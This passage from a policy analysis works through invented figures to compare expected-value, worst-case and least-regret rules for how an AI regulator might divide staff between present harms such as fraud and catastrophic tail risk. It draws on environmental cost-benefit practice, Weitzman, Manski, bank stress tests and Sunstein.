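Employees can raise the chance of detection without taking any inspector's time. In the earlier bias-test example, if the prospect of an inside tip raised that chance from 5% to 10%, the expected penalty would double to €100,000. Illinois forbids developers from punishing certain employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on their report.

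The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who found the same evidence would have to rely on other laws. The Act also rules out private lawsuits, as Morrison Foerster notes, so an employee who suffers retaliation depends on the state to act. In the EU, the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) asks the Commission to strengthen its protection of outsiders who give it information. Regulators also need staff to separate serious tips from grievances and mistakes, and then to find evidence strong enough for a case.

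## Dividing effort by expected harm prevented

Once a regulator has rough estimates of what its rules, audits and cases achieve, it can calculate how to divide its staff among harms. The simplest method is the expected value rule, which minimises probability-weighted harm.

### A worked example

This example uses invented figures, which will also serve to compare the expected value rule with its rivals. A regulator has 100 staff-years to divide between two harms. The first is a present harm, such as AI-enabled fraud, that costs $1 billion a year. The second is the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. Its annual probability is between 0.01% and 1%, a narrower range than the forecasts described earlier. Multiplying cost by probability gives an expected loss from the catastrophe of between $100 million and $10 billion a year.

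Assigning x staff-years to either harm multiplies its expected loss by e^(−x/50), where e is about 2.718. The first staff-year removes about 2% of the loss, 50 staff-years remove 63%, and all 100 remove 86%. Staff who work on the catastrophe lower its probability but not its size.

If the regulator spends x staff-years on the present harm and the rest on the tail risk, the total expected loss is

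present loss × e^(−x/50) + expected tail loss × e^(−(100 − x)/50)

An extra staff-year on either harm removes about one-fiftieth of the loss that remains there. If more loss remains on the tail risk, the regulator gains by moving someone there from the present harm, and it keeps gaining until the marginal returns on both harms are equal. In this example the returns are equal when the remaining losses are equal. Taking logarithms of the two remaining losses gives

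ln(present loss) − x/50 = ln(expected tail loss) − (100 − x)/50

and solving for x gives the present harm's share:

x = 50 + 25 ln(present loss ÷ expected tail loss)

A result below 0 or above 100 means that the regulator should put everyone on one harm.

| Yearly probability of catastrophe | Expected tail loss | Staff-years on present harm | Staff-years on tail risk | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
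| 0.01% | $100 million | 100 | 0 | $2.7 million |
| 0.1% | $1,000 million | 50 | 50 | $7.4 million |
| 0.215% | $2,150 million | 31 | 69 | $10.8 million |
| 0.505% | $5,050 million | 9.5 | 90.5 | $16.5 million |
| 1% | $10,000 million | 0 | 100 | $27.1 million |

If the tail risk has a probability of 0.1%, the two harms have equal expected losses, and an even split of staff cuts the total from $2,000 million to $736 million. Putting everyone on one harm would cut it only to $1,135 million. At 0.01%, all staff should work on the present harm, because the hundredth staff-year there still prevents $2.7 million of expected loss, while the first on the tail risk would prevent only $2 million. The tail risk gets no staff if its probability is below about 0.014% and all of them if it is above about 0.74%. In between, each doubling of the probability moves about 17 staff-years to the tail risk.

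As with the forecasts of AI risk, the average of this range depends on the method. The geometric mean of 0.01% and 1% is 0.1%, which gives the tail risk 50 staff-years. If the regulator spreads its belief evenly over the logarithmic scale, so that a probability between 0.01% and 0.1% is as likely as one between 0.1% and 1%, the mean is 0.215% and the tail risk gets 69 staff-years. The midpoint of the range is 0.505%, which gives the tail risk 90.5.

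These methods are not equally justified. Expected harm is proportional to the probability, so the expected value rule requires the mean of the regulator's beliefs about it. If those beliefs are spread evenly over the logarithmic scale, the geometric mean is their median, not their mean. It leaves out how much more a probability near 1% would add to expected harm than a probability near 0.01% would take away. A regulator that takes the whole range seriously therefore has little reason under this rule to split its staff evenly, but whether it should choose 69 or 90.5 depends on beliefs that it cannot check.

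The example also assumes that staff are equally good at reducing both harms. If tail-risk work takes twice as many people for the same proportional reduction, the tail risk's share at a probability of 0.1% falls only from 50 to about 44. Slower work leaves more of the loss still to be reduced, which partly offsets the smaller proportional reduction each person achieves.

The same arithmetic shows how much a floor can add to total expected loss. If the probability is 0.01%, reserving ten staff-years for the tail risk adds about $12 million a year. If it is 1%, reserving ten for the present harm adds about $118 million a year. Supporters of a floor can reasonably accept either increase, but they should know which one they may be accepting.

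### How environmental regulators apply the rule

Environmental regulators use equal marginal returns in cost-benefit analysis. EPA (2024) explains in its guidelines for economic analysis that a pollution limit is most efficient when the benefit of removing one more unit of pollution equals the cost of removing it. The cost of removing the last unit should also be the same for every polluter. If one factory can remove another ton for $100 and a second would pay $500, the same total reduction costs less when the first factory does more of it.

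An agency with a fixed budget has to stop earlier. In an example from the guidelines, an agency has $1,000 to spend. One option costs the full $1,000 and brings benefits of $2,000. Four others cost $250 each and bring benefits of $750 each. The large option has the highest net benefit of any single option, at $1,000, but the four small ones together have a net benefit of $2,000 for the same cost. (The guidelines misprint this total as $500.) The agency should therefore rank options by benefit per dollar and work down the list until the money runs out.

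An AI regulator can rank its options by harm prevented per staff-year. EPA notes that such a ranking works even if benefits and costs are in different units. The ranking is guaranteed to give the best result only if the options are independent and the agency can carry out any fraction of one. A test that needs ten biologists fails the second condition.

If the regulator in the worked example could choose its own budget, it would hire until the last staff-year prevented only as much harm as it cost. If a staff-year costs $200,000 and the probability is 0.1%, it would hire about 460 people. The gap between the shadow price of $7.4 million and a salary is an argument for a larger budget, though the gap depends on the invented losses.

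To compare deaths with costs, American agencies use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death, divided by the size of the reduction. In an example from *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick 2026), people pay an average of $10 to lower their risk by 1 in 100,000, which gives a value of $1 million. Economists estimate this value from surveys and from choices such as taking a safer job. The central estimate in EPA (2010) was $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, with a standard deviation of $4.7 million. The shadow price in this report's example matches that estimate by coincidence.

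The EPA uses one value per statistical life in all its programmes, partly because the evidence for different values is inconclusive, according to the benefits chapter of its guidelines (EPA, 2024). A single value also keeps marginal returns equal across programmes. If one office valued a life at $10 million and another at $5 million, the first would approve a rule costing $9 million per life saved while the second rejected one costing $6 million. Values have differed between agencies, with the Department of Transportation using $6.0 million and the EPA nearly $7.9 million in 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*.

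The value of a statistical life matters even more for a catastrophe. A disaster that killed a million people would cost $1 trillion at $1 million per life and $7.4 trillion at the EPA's 2006 figure. In the worked example, switching to the EPA figure alone is just enough to move all 100 staff-years to the tail risk when its probability is 0.1%.

Applying such values to human extinction is even more doubtful. The American judge Richard Posner put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion by valuing each life at $50,000 and doubling the total to allow for future generations. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article about legal attempts to stop a particle collider, criticises such sums as fragile. Posner derived the $50,000 from willingness to avoid very unlikely dangers, while workers' choices suggest a value of about $5 million. In the worked example, a hundredfold difference would move 115 staff-years,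 more than the regulator has.

Cost-benefit analysis gives equal weight to gains and losses no matter whose they are. Under the Kaldor-Hicks test, a policy is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. The expected value rule also ignores who bears the harm, so a regulator that cares who suffers has to add a floor or weights of its own.

Some agencies have responded to uncertain estimates by leaving them out. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) reports that on 12 January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, on the grounds that its earlier practice had given the public "false precision and confidence". Hubbell and Krupnick, one of whom had led the EPA's benefits analyses, reply that the agency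 had published uncertainty ranges for decades. The EPA also continued to publish costs, although these are uncertain too. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) reports that the EPA later proposed weaker controls on plants that sterilise equipment with ethylene oxide, a carcinogen, and estimated the industry's savings but not the lost health benefits.

In *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, Robinson warns that leaving out a benefit has the same effect on the total as valuing it at zero. The EPA had expected the 2024 limit on fine particles to cost about $590 million and bring over $22 billion in benefits in 2032. No plausible uncertainty would reduce those benefits to zero. An AI regulator that omits a catastrophe from its estimates because nobody agrees on its probability in effect sets that probability to zero. In the worked example, it would then assign all its staff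 to the present harm.

### Risk aversion and correlated failures

The expected value rule treats a certain loss of $1,000 million and a 0.1% chance of losing $1 trillion as equally bad. Many people would find the gamble worse. Markowitz's formula lets an investor express that attitude by subtracting a penalty for variance from the expected return. A regulator, which wants losses to be low, adds the penalty and chooses the division with the lowest value of

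expected loss + (a/2) × variance of loss

where a is zero for a regulator that does not mind risk and larger for one that does.

In the worked example, if a catastrophe of size S has a small probability q, the expected loss is q × S and the variance is close to q × S², so the penalty multiplies the expected tail loss by 1 + aS/2, whatever the probability. It hardly changes the weight of the present harm, which is fairly steady. If risk aversion doubles the weight of the catastrophe, the regulator should move about 17 staff-years to it, just as if the probability had doubled. Anyone who argues for more tail-risk staff should therefore say whether they think the catastrophe is more likely or are more averse to it.

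Markowitz's formula also covers programmes that tend to succeed or fail together. If a regulator puts a share w of its staff on one programme and the rest on another, the variance of the combined result is

w²s₁² + (1 − w)²s₂² + 2w(1 − w)r s₁s₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two results and r is their correlation, from −1 to 1. Suppose, as before, that each programme has a 30% chance of achieving nothing, and count a success as 1. Putting everyone on one gives a variance of 0.21. An even split halves it to 0.105 if the programmes are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.5 the variance is 0.158, and the chance that both fail is 19.5% instead of 9%.

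Harms can also be linked, so that one makes another more likely. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) reviews how climate economists model such links. In one model, five possible tipping points, including ice sheet collapse and Amazon rainforest dieback, can affect one another's likelihood. Together they raise the estimated damage from an extra ton of carbon dioxide nearly eightfold, although the loss of the Greenland ice sheet adds little when considered alone. A regulator that scored AI-assisted cyberattacks and loss of control separately could underestimate both.

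Risk aversion does not always call for more protection. The same review describes models in which the main uncertainty is future economic growth, and in those models greater risk aversion sometimes lowers the estimated damage from a ton of carbon. In models with tipping points, greater risk aversion always raises the estimate.

### Audits that reduce two harms

Some work reduces both harms, such as an audit of how well a company detects misuse of its model. Its marginal return is the sum of what it prevents on each. In the worked example with a probability of 0.1% and an even split, a specialist prevents $7.4 million of harm per staff-year. If a staff-year of joint auditing is only 60% as effective against each harm, it prevents $8.8 million in total and is the better choice. If the regulator did only joint audits, the total expected loss would be $602 million instead of $736 million. At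 an even split, joint audits are worthwhile if their effectiveness, averaged over the two harms, is more than half that of specialist work.

A joint auditor can be worthwhile even where the formula assigns nobody to the tail risk. If the tail risk has a probability of 0.01% and all 100 specialists work on the present harm, replacing one of them with a joint auditor prevents $2.8 million in expected harm instead of $2.7 million.

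American regulators have long counted such side effects. Hubbell and Krupnick cite the national speed limit of 55 miles per hour, which Congress introduced in 1974 to save fuel and which also reduced road deaths. In January 2026 the EPA objected to counting reductions in fine particles under rules aimed at other pollutants, but leaving them out makes a measure look worse than it is. Regulators should also subtract harmful side effects. An audit that obliges a company to publish how its safeguards work might help consumers compare chatbots but also help criminals get past the safeguards.

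### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The worked example assumes that the catastrophe costs exactly $1 trillion. The economist Martin Weitzman studied what happens to expected value calculations when nobody can put a limit on the loss. His main subject was climate change, but *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) also lists "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen other dangers whose worst cases might be comparable.

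The problem arises from fat tails. A probability distribution has a fat tail if the chance of more extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, compared two distributions for the warming that a doubling of greenhouse gases would eventually cause. Both gave a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. For warming of at least 10°C, the fat-tailed distribution gave a 1.4% chance, 20,000 times the 7 in 10 million given by the thin-tailed one. Ordinary data come mostly from the middle of the range, so they provide little evidence about which distribution is right.

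The theorem combines fat tails with risk aversion. An extra dollar is worth more to people who have lost almost everything. In Weitzman's numerical examples, it is worth 100 times as much to a society that has lost 90% of its consumption. Suppose that economic growth, after subtracting the damage from climate change, follows a bell curve whose width people must estimate from a limited number of observations. Because they are unsure of the width, their forecast has a fat tail even though the bell curve has a thin one. As disasters get worse, their probability shrinks only as a power of their scale, while the value of an extra dollar grows exponentially, so the expected value of a dollar reliably available in the future is infinite.

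To avoid the infinity, Weitzman assumed that consumption cannot fall below some minimum. He tied this minimum to a civilisation's version of the value of a statistical life, which measures how much consumption a society would give up, per unit of probability, to reduce the chance of its own end. Under his dismal theorem, as this value grows, the expected value of the future dollar grows without limit, however many observations people have collected.

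How much a society would pay to remove a catastrophic risk depends on the value of its survival, which nobody knows. Weitzman calculated that if this value is 1,000 times annual consumption, a society facing a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe would pay about 83% of its consumption to remove the danger. If it is 100 times annual consumption, roughly the ratio for an individual life, the society would pay 33%.

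The regulator in the worked example faces the same difficulty even without risk aversion. Suppose the yearly chance of losing at least $1 trillion is 0.1%, and the chance falls tenfold each time the loss grows tenfold. The regulator has to decide how large a loss to include. If it counts every larger loss as $1 trillion, the tail risk gets 50 staff-years. The tail risk gets 80 staff-years if the limit is $10 trillion, 93 if it is $100 trillion, and all 100 if it is $1,000 trillion. Each tenfold increase in the limit adds $2.3 billion to the expected loss. If the chance fell a hundredfold for each tenfold increase in size, the tail risk would never get more than 67 staff-years, however high the limit.

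### Replies to the theorem

The economist William Nordhaus, whose climate models Weitzman had criticised, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on how uncertainty is structured and how strongly people dislike risk (Nordhaus 2010). Both conditions are open to challenge. The infinity disappears if the value of an extra dollar stops rising at some level of poverty, or if the tail becomes thin beyond some point. Weitzman accepted this but thought it solved little, because the result would then depend on the limit the economist chose. The variants of the worked example support him, since the regulator's staffing changed greatly with the limit and no evidence determined where to put it.

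Another reply is that people learn and can change course. Weitzman agreed that this should influence policy, but greenhouse gases keep warming the planet for centuries after their release. AI regulators, by contrast, can learn from each new model within months, although an AI catastrophe might also develop faster than the climate changes.

If the theorem applies to every conceivable disaster, taking it literally could stop all progress. Weitzman answered that regulators must judge each danger by how much they know about its limits. Astronomers know the orbits of many asteroids and how often large ones have struck, so they know fairly well that the chance of an impact is small. Genetically modified crops seemed less alarming to him than climate change because natural selection has already tried countless combinations of genes. By that test, an AI catastrophe is more like climate change than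 an asteroid impact, since it has no past record and no agreed upper limit. But regulators cannot use the theorem to rank two such dangers, because infinite expected losses cannot be compared.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

A related objection to the expected value rule is what philosophers call fanaticism. The rule can assign the whole budget to a very unlikely harm if the potential loss is large enough. In the worked example, a harm with a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a $1,000 trillion loss counts as much as the present harm and gets 50 staff-years. If someone claims that the loss would be ten times larger, that harm gets all 100. Anyone who wants the regulator's attention can describe a bigger disaster, and a probability of one in a million is hard to refute with evidence.

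Recent work on AI shows how much the rule can require even at moderate probabilities. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates what a government that cared equally about everyone would pay to avoid an AI catastrophe. Even at a risk of about 1%, the figure it uses for the computer scientist Yann LeCun's low estimate, the government would pay at least 10% of all consumption every year. The paper concludes that the world spends far too little on AI safety, but a reader may instead conclude that something is wrong with the method.

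One remedy is to ignore probabilities below a threshold, but any threshold is hard to defend. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which concerns a particle collider, concedes that demanding a yearly probability far below one in 10¹⁵ might be too strict. A regulator that ignored everything below 0.05% could also dismiss a serious danger by listing each route to it separately. Five routes to the same catastrophe, each with a probability of 0.02%, add up to 0.1%, enough to justify half the staff in the worked example.

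A better remedy is to ask what a staff-year would change. The expected value rule counts the harm that work prevents, so a vast loss deserves staff only if they can make it less likely. Someone who warns of a one-in-a-million disaster should be able to name a task and explain how it would lower the probability. Many far-fetched claims fail this test because nobody knows whether the work would help or make matters worse. The test does not rule out the catastrophe in the worked example, because its probability is at least 1 in 10,000 a year and staff can do identifiable work on it, such as testing whether a model's safeguards resist requests for help with a pathogen. The regulator still has to choose a probability from the range, and which harm gets all the staff can depend on that choice.

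## Planning for the worst case or for the least regret

Two other rules don't require the regulator to choose a single probability from the range. It only has to list the states of the world it considers possible and calculate the loss from each division of staff in each state. In the worked example, the states are the yearly probabilities of catastrophe from 0.01% to 1%.

The worst-case rule picks the division whose largest loss is smallest. The statistician Abraham Wald studied this approach in 1950 for decisions with unknown probabilities. The regret rule, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, picks the division whose largest regret is smallest. Regret in each state is the extra loss compared with the best division for that state.

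As Manski (2025) explains in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, the worst-case rule compares outcomes in absolute terms, while the regret rule compares each outcome with the best achievable in the same state. The two rules are equivalent only in special cases, mainly when the best achievable result is the same in every state. The worked example is not such a case, because the lowest expected loss a perfectly informed regulator could achieve is $235 million a year at a probability of 0.01% and $2,353 million at 1%.

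### The worked example without a probability

The table shows four ways to divide the 100 staff-years, with yearly figures in millions of dollars.

| Staff-years on present harm / tail risk | Loss at 0.01% | Loss at 1% | Regret at 0.01% | Regret at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 235 | 10,135 | 0 | 7,782 |
| 50 / 50 | 405 | 4,047 | 169 | 1,693 |
| 23 / 77 | 654 | 2,772 | 419 | 419 |
| 0 / 100 | 1,014 | 2,353 | 778 | 0 |

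However the staff-years are divided, the loss is largest when the probability is 1%. The worst-case rule therefore gives the same result as the expected value rule with the probability fixed at 1%, and all 100 staff-years go to the tail risk.

For the regret rule, the regulator needs to check only the two ends of the range. Each division suits some probability best, and its regret grows as the true probability moves away from that one in either direction. Let s be the share of the expected tail loss that remains after the staff have done their work. The two regrets are then

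regret at 0.01% = remaining present loss + 100s − 235

regret at 1% = remaining present loss + 10,000s − 2,353

Moving someone from the present harm to the tail risk raises the regret at 0.01% and lowers it at 1%, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. Setting them equal cancels the present loss and leaves 9,900s = 2,118, so s is 0.214. Since s is also e^(−(tail staff)/50), the tail risk gets −50 × ln 0.214, or about 77, staff. The present harm gets the other 23, and the largest regret is $419 million.

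Under the regret rule, an even split does about four times as badly as this division, and putting everyone on the tail risk does nearly twice as badly. Under the expected value rule, the regulator would choose the same 77 if it believed the probability was about 0.3%. The regret rule therefore gives the same division as a middling probability would, but the regulator doesn't have to believe in that probability to use it.

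### Manski's case for splitting

In the worked example, diminishing returns give the regulator a reason to split its staff. Manski argues that ignorance alone can justify a split, even when returns do not diminish.

Manski's best-known illustration, in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (2009), is a new disease called x-pox that infects a whole community and kills everyone who goes untreated. Researchers have two treatments and know that one of them works, but not which. Taking both is fatal, and there is no time for a trial. If the health agency gives everyone the same treatment, either everyone lives or everyone dies, whereas giving each treatment to half the community saves exactly half.

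Manski thinks people can reasonably argue for either course. The worst-case rule and the regret rule give the same answer, the even split, because the best achievable result, in which everyone lives, is the same in both states. Under the expected value rule, if the agency thought one treatment had a 51% chance of being the right one, it would give that treatment to everybody and accept a 49% chance that the whole community dies.

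The general formula covers any choice between two policies, A and B, when the planner does not know which is better. Let M(A) be the most by which A could turn out to beat B, and M(B) the most by which B could beat A. If the planner gives a share d of the population policy B, its regret could reach d × M(A) if A is better and (1 − d) × M(B) if B is better. The two are equal, and the larger is smallest, when

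share given to B = M(B) ÷ (M(A) + M(B))

In the x-pox case M(A) and M(B) are equal, so the share is a half. In another example from Manski's 2009 paper, a school district could add a summer programme before high school. Pupils now complete 2.7 of the four grades on average. With the programme the average could be anything from 0 to 4, so the programme could raise it by up to 1.3 grades or lower it by up to 2.7. The formula assigns 1.3 ÷ 4, or 32.5%, of pupils to the programme.

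A least-regret planner assigns some people to each policy whenever either policy might be better. An expected value planner with the same constant returns would assign everyone to the policy with the higher average.

The formula needs adjusting for a regulator's staff because returns diminish. Putting everyone on the tail risk could beat putting everyone on the present harm by up to $7,782 million, or fall short by up to $778 million. If half the staff on a task achieved half of what the full staff would, the formula would give the tail risk 91 staff-years. With diminishing returns, the regulator keeps more people on the present harm, and the tail risk gets 77 staff-years.

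### When a planner should not split

Manski (2023) lists several exceptions in his lecture slides, *Social Planning under Uncertainty*. One is that the regret rule doesn't always call for a split when there are more than two policies. A regulator has many harms on its register, so it cannot assume that each deserves some staff just because nobody knows which matters most.

Splitting can also have a fixed cost. Manski subtracts this cost from the benefits of any split, and the planner may then do better to put everyone on one policy. In the worked example, the largest regret is $419 million for the split and $778 million for working only on the tail risk. The regulator should work only on the tail risk if running two programmes instead of one would cost more than the difference, about $360 million a year in lost effectiveness. That threshold is high because the example's invented losses are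 large. A smaller regulator could easily reach its own threshold if its second team would be too small to finish an investigation.

Manski introduced the fixed cost to represent the ethical objection that people in the same position should get the same treatment. Splitting people by lottery gives them the same chance beforehand but different treatment afterwards. He reports that proposals to diversify treatments for people are controversial, although diversifying investments is not. Societies do accept some lotteries, such as random tax audits, airport screening and jury service.

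This objection applies to some of a regulator's decisions more than others. If two companies sell similar hiring programs and one is drawn for an audit, that company may complain, because the two are in the same position. Victims of fraud and possible victims of an epidemic are in different positions, so dividing staff between them does not break a rule of equal treatment, though it may be unfair for the reasons that supporters of a floor give.

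Applying different rules to different companies doesn't always contain the damage. Manski's example is carbon emissions. Governments could set different limits for different companies, but everyone shares one climate, so the companies with lax limits would harm people everywhere. Similarly, a regulator that tested a lighter safety rule on half of the developers of the most dangerous AI models would expose the whole population to any resulting catastrophe. The regulator can still divide its own staff among harms, because that does not require anyone to run a riskier model.

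### Who decides what the worst case is

Under both rules, the planner chooses which states of the world to consider instead of assigning them probabilities. Manski describes the list of states as subjective, though not arbitrary, and points out that a planner treats any state missing from it as impossible.

The results are sensitive to that list. If the regulator lowers the top of the range from 1% to 0.5%, the worst-case rule moves 10 staff-years back to the present harm, and the regret rule moves 15. The bottom of the range matters far less, since lowering it from 0.01% to zero changes the regret rule's tail share only from 77 to 75. Anyone who wants more staff for the tail risk therefore has a reason to argue for a higher upper limit, which is also the hardest figure to refute with evidence.

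The answer also depends on how the regulator describes the states. The example treats each probability as a state. Suppose the regulator instead lists two states for the coming year, one with the catastrophe and one without it. Its staff cannot make the catastrophe smaller, so the worst outcome under every division is a loss of $1 trillion plus whatever remains of the present harm. Because the regulator can reduce only the present harm, the worst-case rule now puts all 100 staff-years there. This reverses the earlier answer, even though the facts and the rule are the same.

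Bank regulators have to choose a worst case every year. The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) describes a hypothetical global recession, which the Fed uses to estimate whether large banks would survive one. US unemployment rises from 4.5% to 10% by the third quarter of 2027. Share prices fall by about 58% within three quarters, house prices by 30% and commercial property prices by 39%. The scenario runs until early 2029 and specifies 28 variables. Banks with large trading operations face an additional market shock, and some must also cope with the default of their largest trading partner.

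Officials use guides that narrow the range of values for variables such as unemployment and house prices, rather than searching for the worst recession they can imagine. They then use a small model of the economy to calculate how far output, incomes and inflation would fall alongside the chosen rise in unemployment. The officials published a draft and took comments until 1 December 2025. The final version kept the story and severity but updated the starting figures and softened the shocks to certain commodities and mortgage-backed securities. The guides were still only a proposal when the officials used them.

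The Federal Reserve says the scenario is not a forecast, and its details change from year to year. Unemployment peaked at 10% in both the 2025 and 2026 scenarios, but output fell by 7.8% in the first and 4.6% in the second, and commercial property prices fell by 30% and then 39%, according to results the Federal Reserve (2026) published in June. "Severely adverse" is thus a level of severity that officials have chosen.

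The 32 banks in the 2026 test would lose almost $708 billion in the scenario, and their main capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Finds Large Banks Can Manage “Severely Adverse Stress”*. The Federal Reserve uses the results in part to decide how much capital each bank must hold. The test requires banks only to survive the scenario, whereas the worst-case rule would have them minimize their losses in it.

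An AI regulator could copy the procedure by publishing the highest probability of catastrophe it will plan for, with its reasons, and taking comments before fixing the figure. Developers would probably argue for a low figure, as banks have reason to argue for a mild recession. The regulator would have a weaker answer than the Federal Reserve has, because officials can compare a hypothetical recession with real ones but have no such comparison for an AI catastrophe.

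### Regret across 100 climate models

Climate economists have applied the regret rule on a much larger scale. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, built 100 models of the climate and the economy by combining published parts: five projections of population, growth and emissions, two climate models, two accounts of the cost of cutting emissions, and five estimates of the damage from warming. For each model they calculated the best path for cutting carbon dioxide emissions. They then tried each path in all 100 models and ranked the paths by their largest regret.

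The winning path reaches net-zero emissions in 2050. About 80% of the paths get there after 2050, and 30% after 2100. Under the winning path, peak warming averages 2.2°C and stays at or below 2.6°C in every model. Across all the paths, it averages 2.6°C and reaches 5°C in the worst combination of path and model.

The rule favours fast cuts because emitting too much carbon causes more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tons too much causes on average four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret is about 15 times as high. The highest regrets come mostly from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth. The two mistakes in the worked example are similarly unequal, since neglecting the tail risk causes a regret of up to $7,782 million and neglecting the present harm causes up to $778 million.

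Rennels and colleagues also calculated the path that is best on average if all 100 models are equally likely. It ends emissions nearly 30 years later than the least-regret path. They take this as evidence that averaging over models leads to weaker policy than minimizing regret.

Another of their results makes that reading doubtful. The path with the lowest average regret also ends emissions in 2050. But minimising average regret is mathematically the same as maximising average welfare, because the best achievable result in each model does not depend on the path chosen. The path with the lowest average regret should therefore match the equal-probability path if both came from the same set of candidates. The two paths differ, and they did not come from the same set. The regret calculations covered only the 100 paths that were each best in some model, while the equal-probability path was calculated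 separately and lies outside that set. Some of the 30-year gap may therefore come from the list of candidates and not from aversion to regret.

The study has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. The models leave out climate tipping points, which might strengthen the case for fast cuts, and cover only a narrow range of views on what cutting emissions costs. Policymakers in the models never learn or change course. The finding that the two mistakes are unequal does not depend on how the candidates were chosen. It is also the more useful finding for an AI regulator, which can ask whether its own possible errors are unequal before it calculates anything.

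### Ignored evidence and irrelevant options

Under the worst-case rule, a regulator may ignore all the evidence it has. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, consider a government deciding whether to adopt a policy based on estimates of its effect in other countries. Because countries differ, these estimates never settle the effect at home, and the government accepts that the policy might do harm. It knows what happens if it does nothing. If the policy is harmful, any chance of adopting it makes the expected result worse than doing nothing. Under the worst-case rule, the government therefore keeps the status quo, however good the foreign estimates look.

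The proof requires that the status quo can turn out as badly when it is the right choice as when it is the wrong one. An AI regulator would meet that condition if it knew how well its present method of auditing hiring programs worked and were considering a new method that might make bias better or worse. The worked example does not meet it, because a regulator with nobody on the tail risk does worst at the probability that makes this the wrong choice. So the rule that sends all the staff to a little-understood catastrophe can also stop the regulator from ever trying a better way to fight a familiar harm.

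The regret rule can give a different answer when someone adds an option that nobody would choose. Suppose the regulator in the worked example has only two plans, which put 85 or 70 staff-years on the tail risk. The 85 plan loses $186 million more than the 70 plan if the probability is 0.01%, but $447 million less if it is 1%. Under the regret rule, the regulator picks the 85 plan.

Now an official proposes a third plan, which puts everyone on the present harm. The regulator rejects it because its regret could reach $7,568 million. But at a probability of 0.01% it is the best of the three plans, so the regret of the other two in that state is now measured against it. The largest regret of the 85 plan rises to $524 million, while that of the 70 plan stays at $447 million. Adding the rejected plan therefore makes the regulator switch from the 85 plan to the 70 plan.

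Defenders of the regret rule can reply that the third plan is relevant because it shows how much better the regulator could have done. That is a fair defence if the plan is available. But the rule also lets whoever writes the list of options influence the result, so the regulator should settle the list before calculating and include every lawful and feasible division. The expected value and worst-case rules do not have this weakness.

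Montiel Olea and colleagues also found that when the evidence leaves a policy's effect very uncertain, infinitely many decision rules can minimize maximum regret. Two of these rules can recommend giving the policy to different shares of the population based on the same data. The researchers suggest choosing the rule that splits the population least often. That rule adopts or rejects the policy for everyone whenever the estimated range of the policy's effect lies entirely on one side of zero.

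### Sunstein's conditions for the worst-case rule

In *Maximin*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2020) calls the worst-case rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general but finds it attractive in four situations: the worst outcomes are very bad and fairly likely; they are very unlikely but so bad that preventing them is still worth the cost; the distribution of outcomes has a fat tail; or nobody can assign probabilities at all. In the first two, ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports preventing the worst case, so the rule adds little. Its independent justification rests mainly on the fourth.

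In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) develops that justification from the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls thought the rule reasonable when people cannot assign probabilities, care little about gains beyond the minimum the rule guarantees, and could hardly accept some outcomes of the alternatives. Stephen Gardiner, who applied these conditions to environmental policy, gives the example of choosing between an option that brings either $100 or a bullet and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, most people would take the second. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, which excludes merely imagined disasters.

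One objection is that these conditions make the rule trivial, since nobody needs a theory to avoid a catastrophe at almost no cost. Sunstein largely agrees. Real precautions are expensive, and he notes that genetically modified crops and nuclear power, which earlier writers used to illustrate the rule, now look like poor examples. He warns that preventing every worst case from AI would sacrifice extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. That warning applies more to bans and strict rules than to staffing, because testing a model's safeguards does not take the model off the market.

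Economists have objected that only someone with an infinite dislike of risk would follow the rule. Sunstein replies that the objection assumes people know the probabilities, while the rule is meant for people who don't. He concedes that a version of the objection may hold when the probability is known to lie in a low range. The worked example has such a range, so the objection is some reason not to put all 100 staff-years on the tail risk.

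Milton Friedman and others went further and denied that such uncertainty exists, arguing that people's choices reveal the probabilities they have in mind. Sunstein answers that his two Labradors' choices also reveal probabilities, but nobody would conclude that the dogs know the odds. He accepts that regulators can usually give at least a range, and that complete ignorance is rare.

His strongest argument against the rule is that it can exhaust a budget. Suppose a society faces 10 or 20 possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities, and as many harms that are extremely bad but not catastrophic, some of them 90% likely. Under the worst-case rule, it might spend everything on the first few catastrophes and have nothing left for harms that are almost certain to happen. A regulator with a fixed staff has a similar limit from the start.

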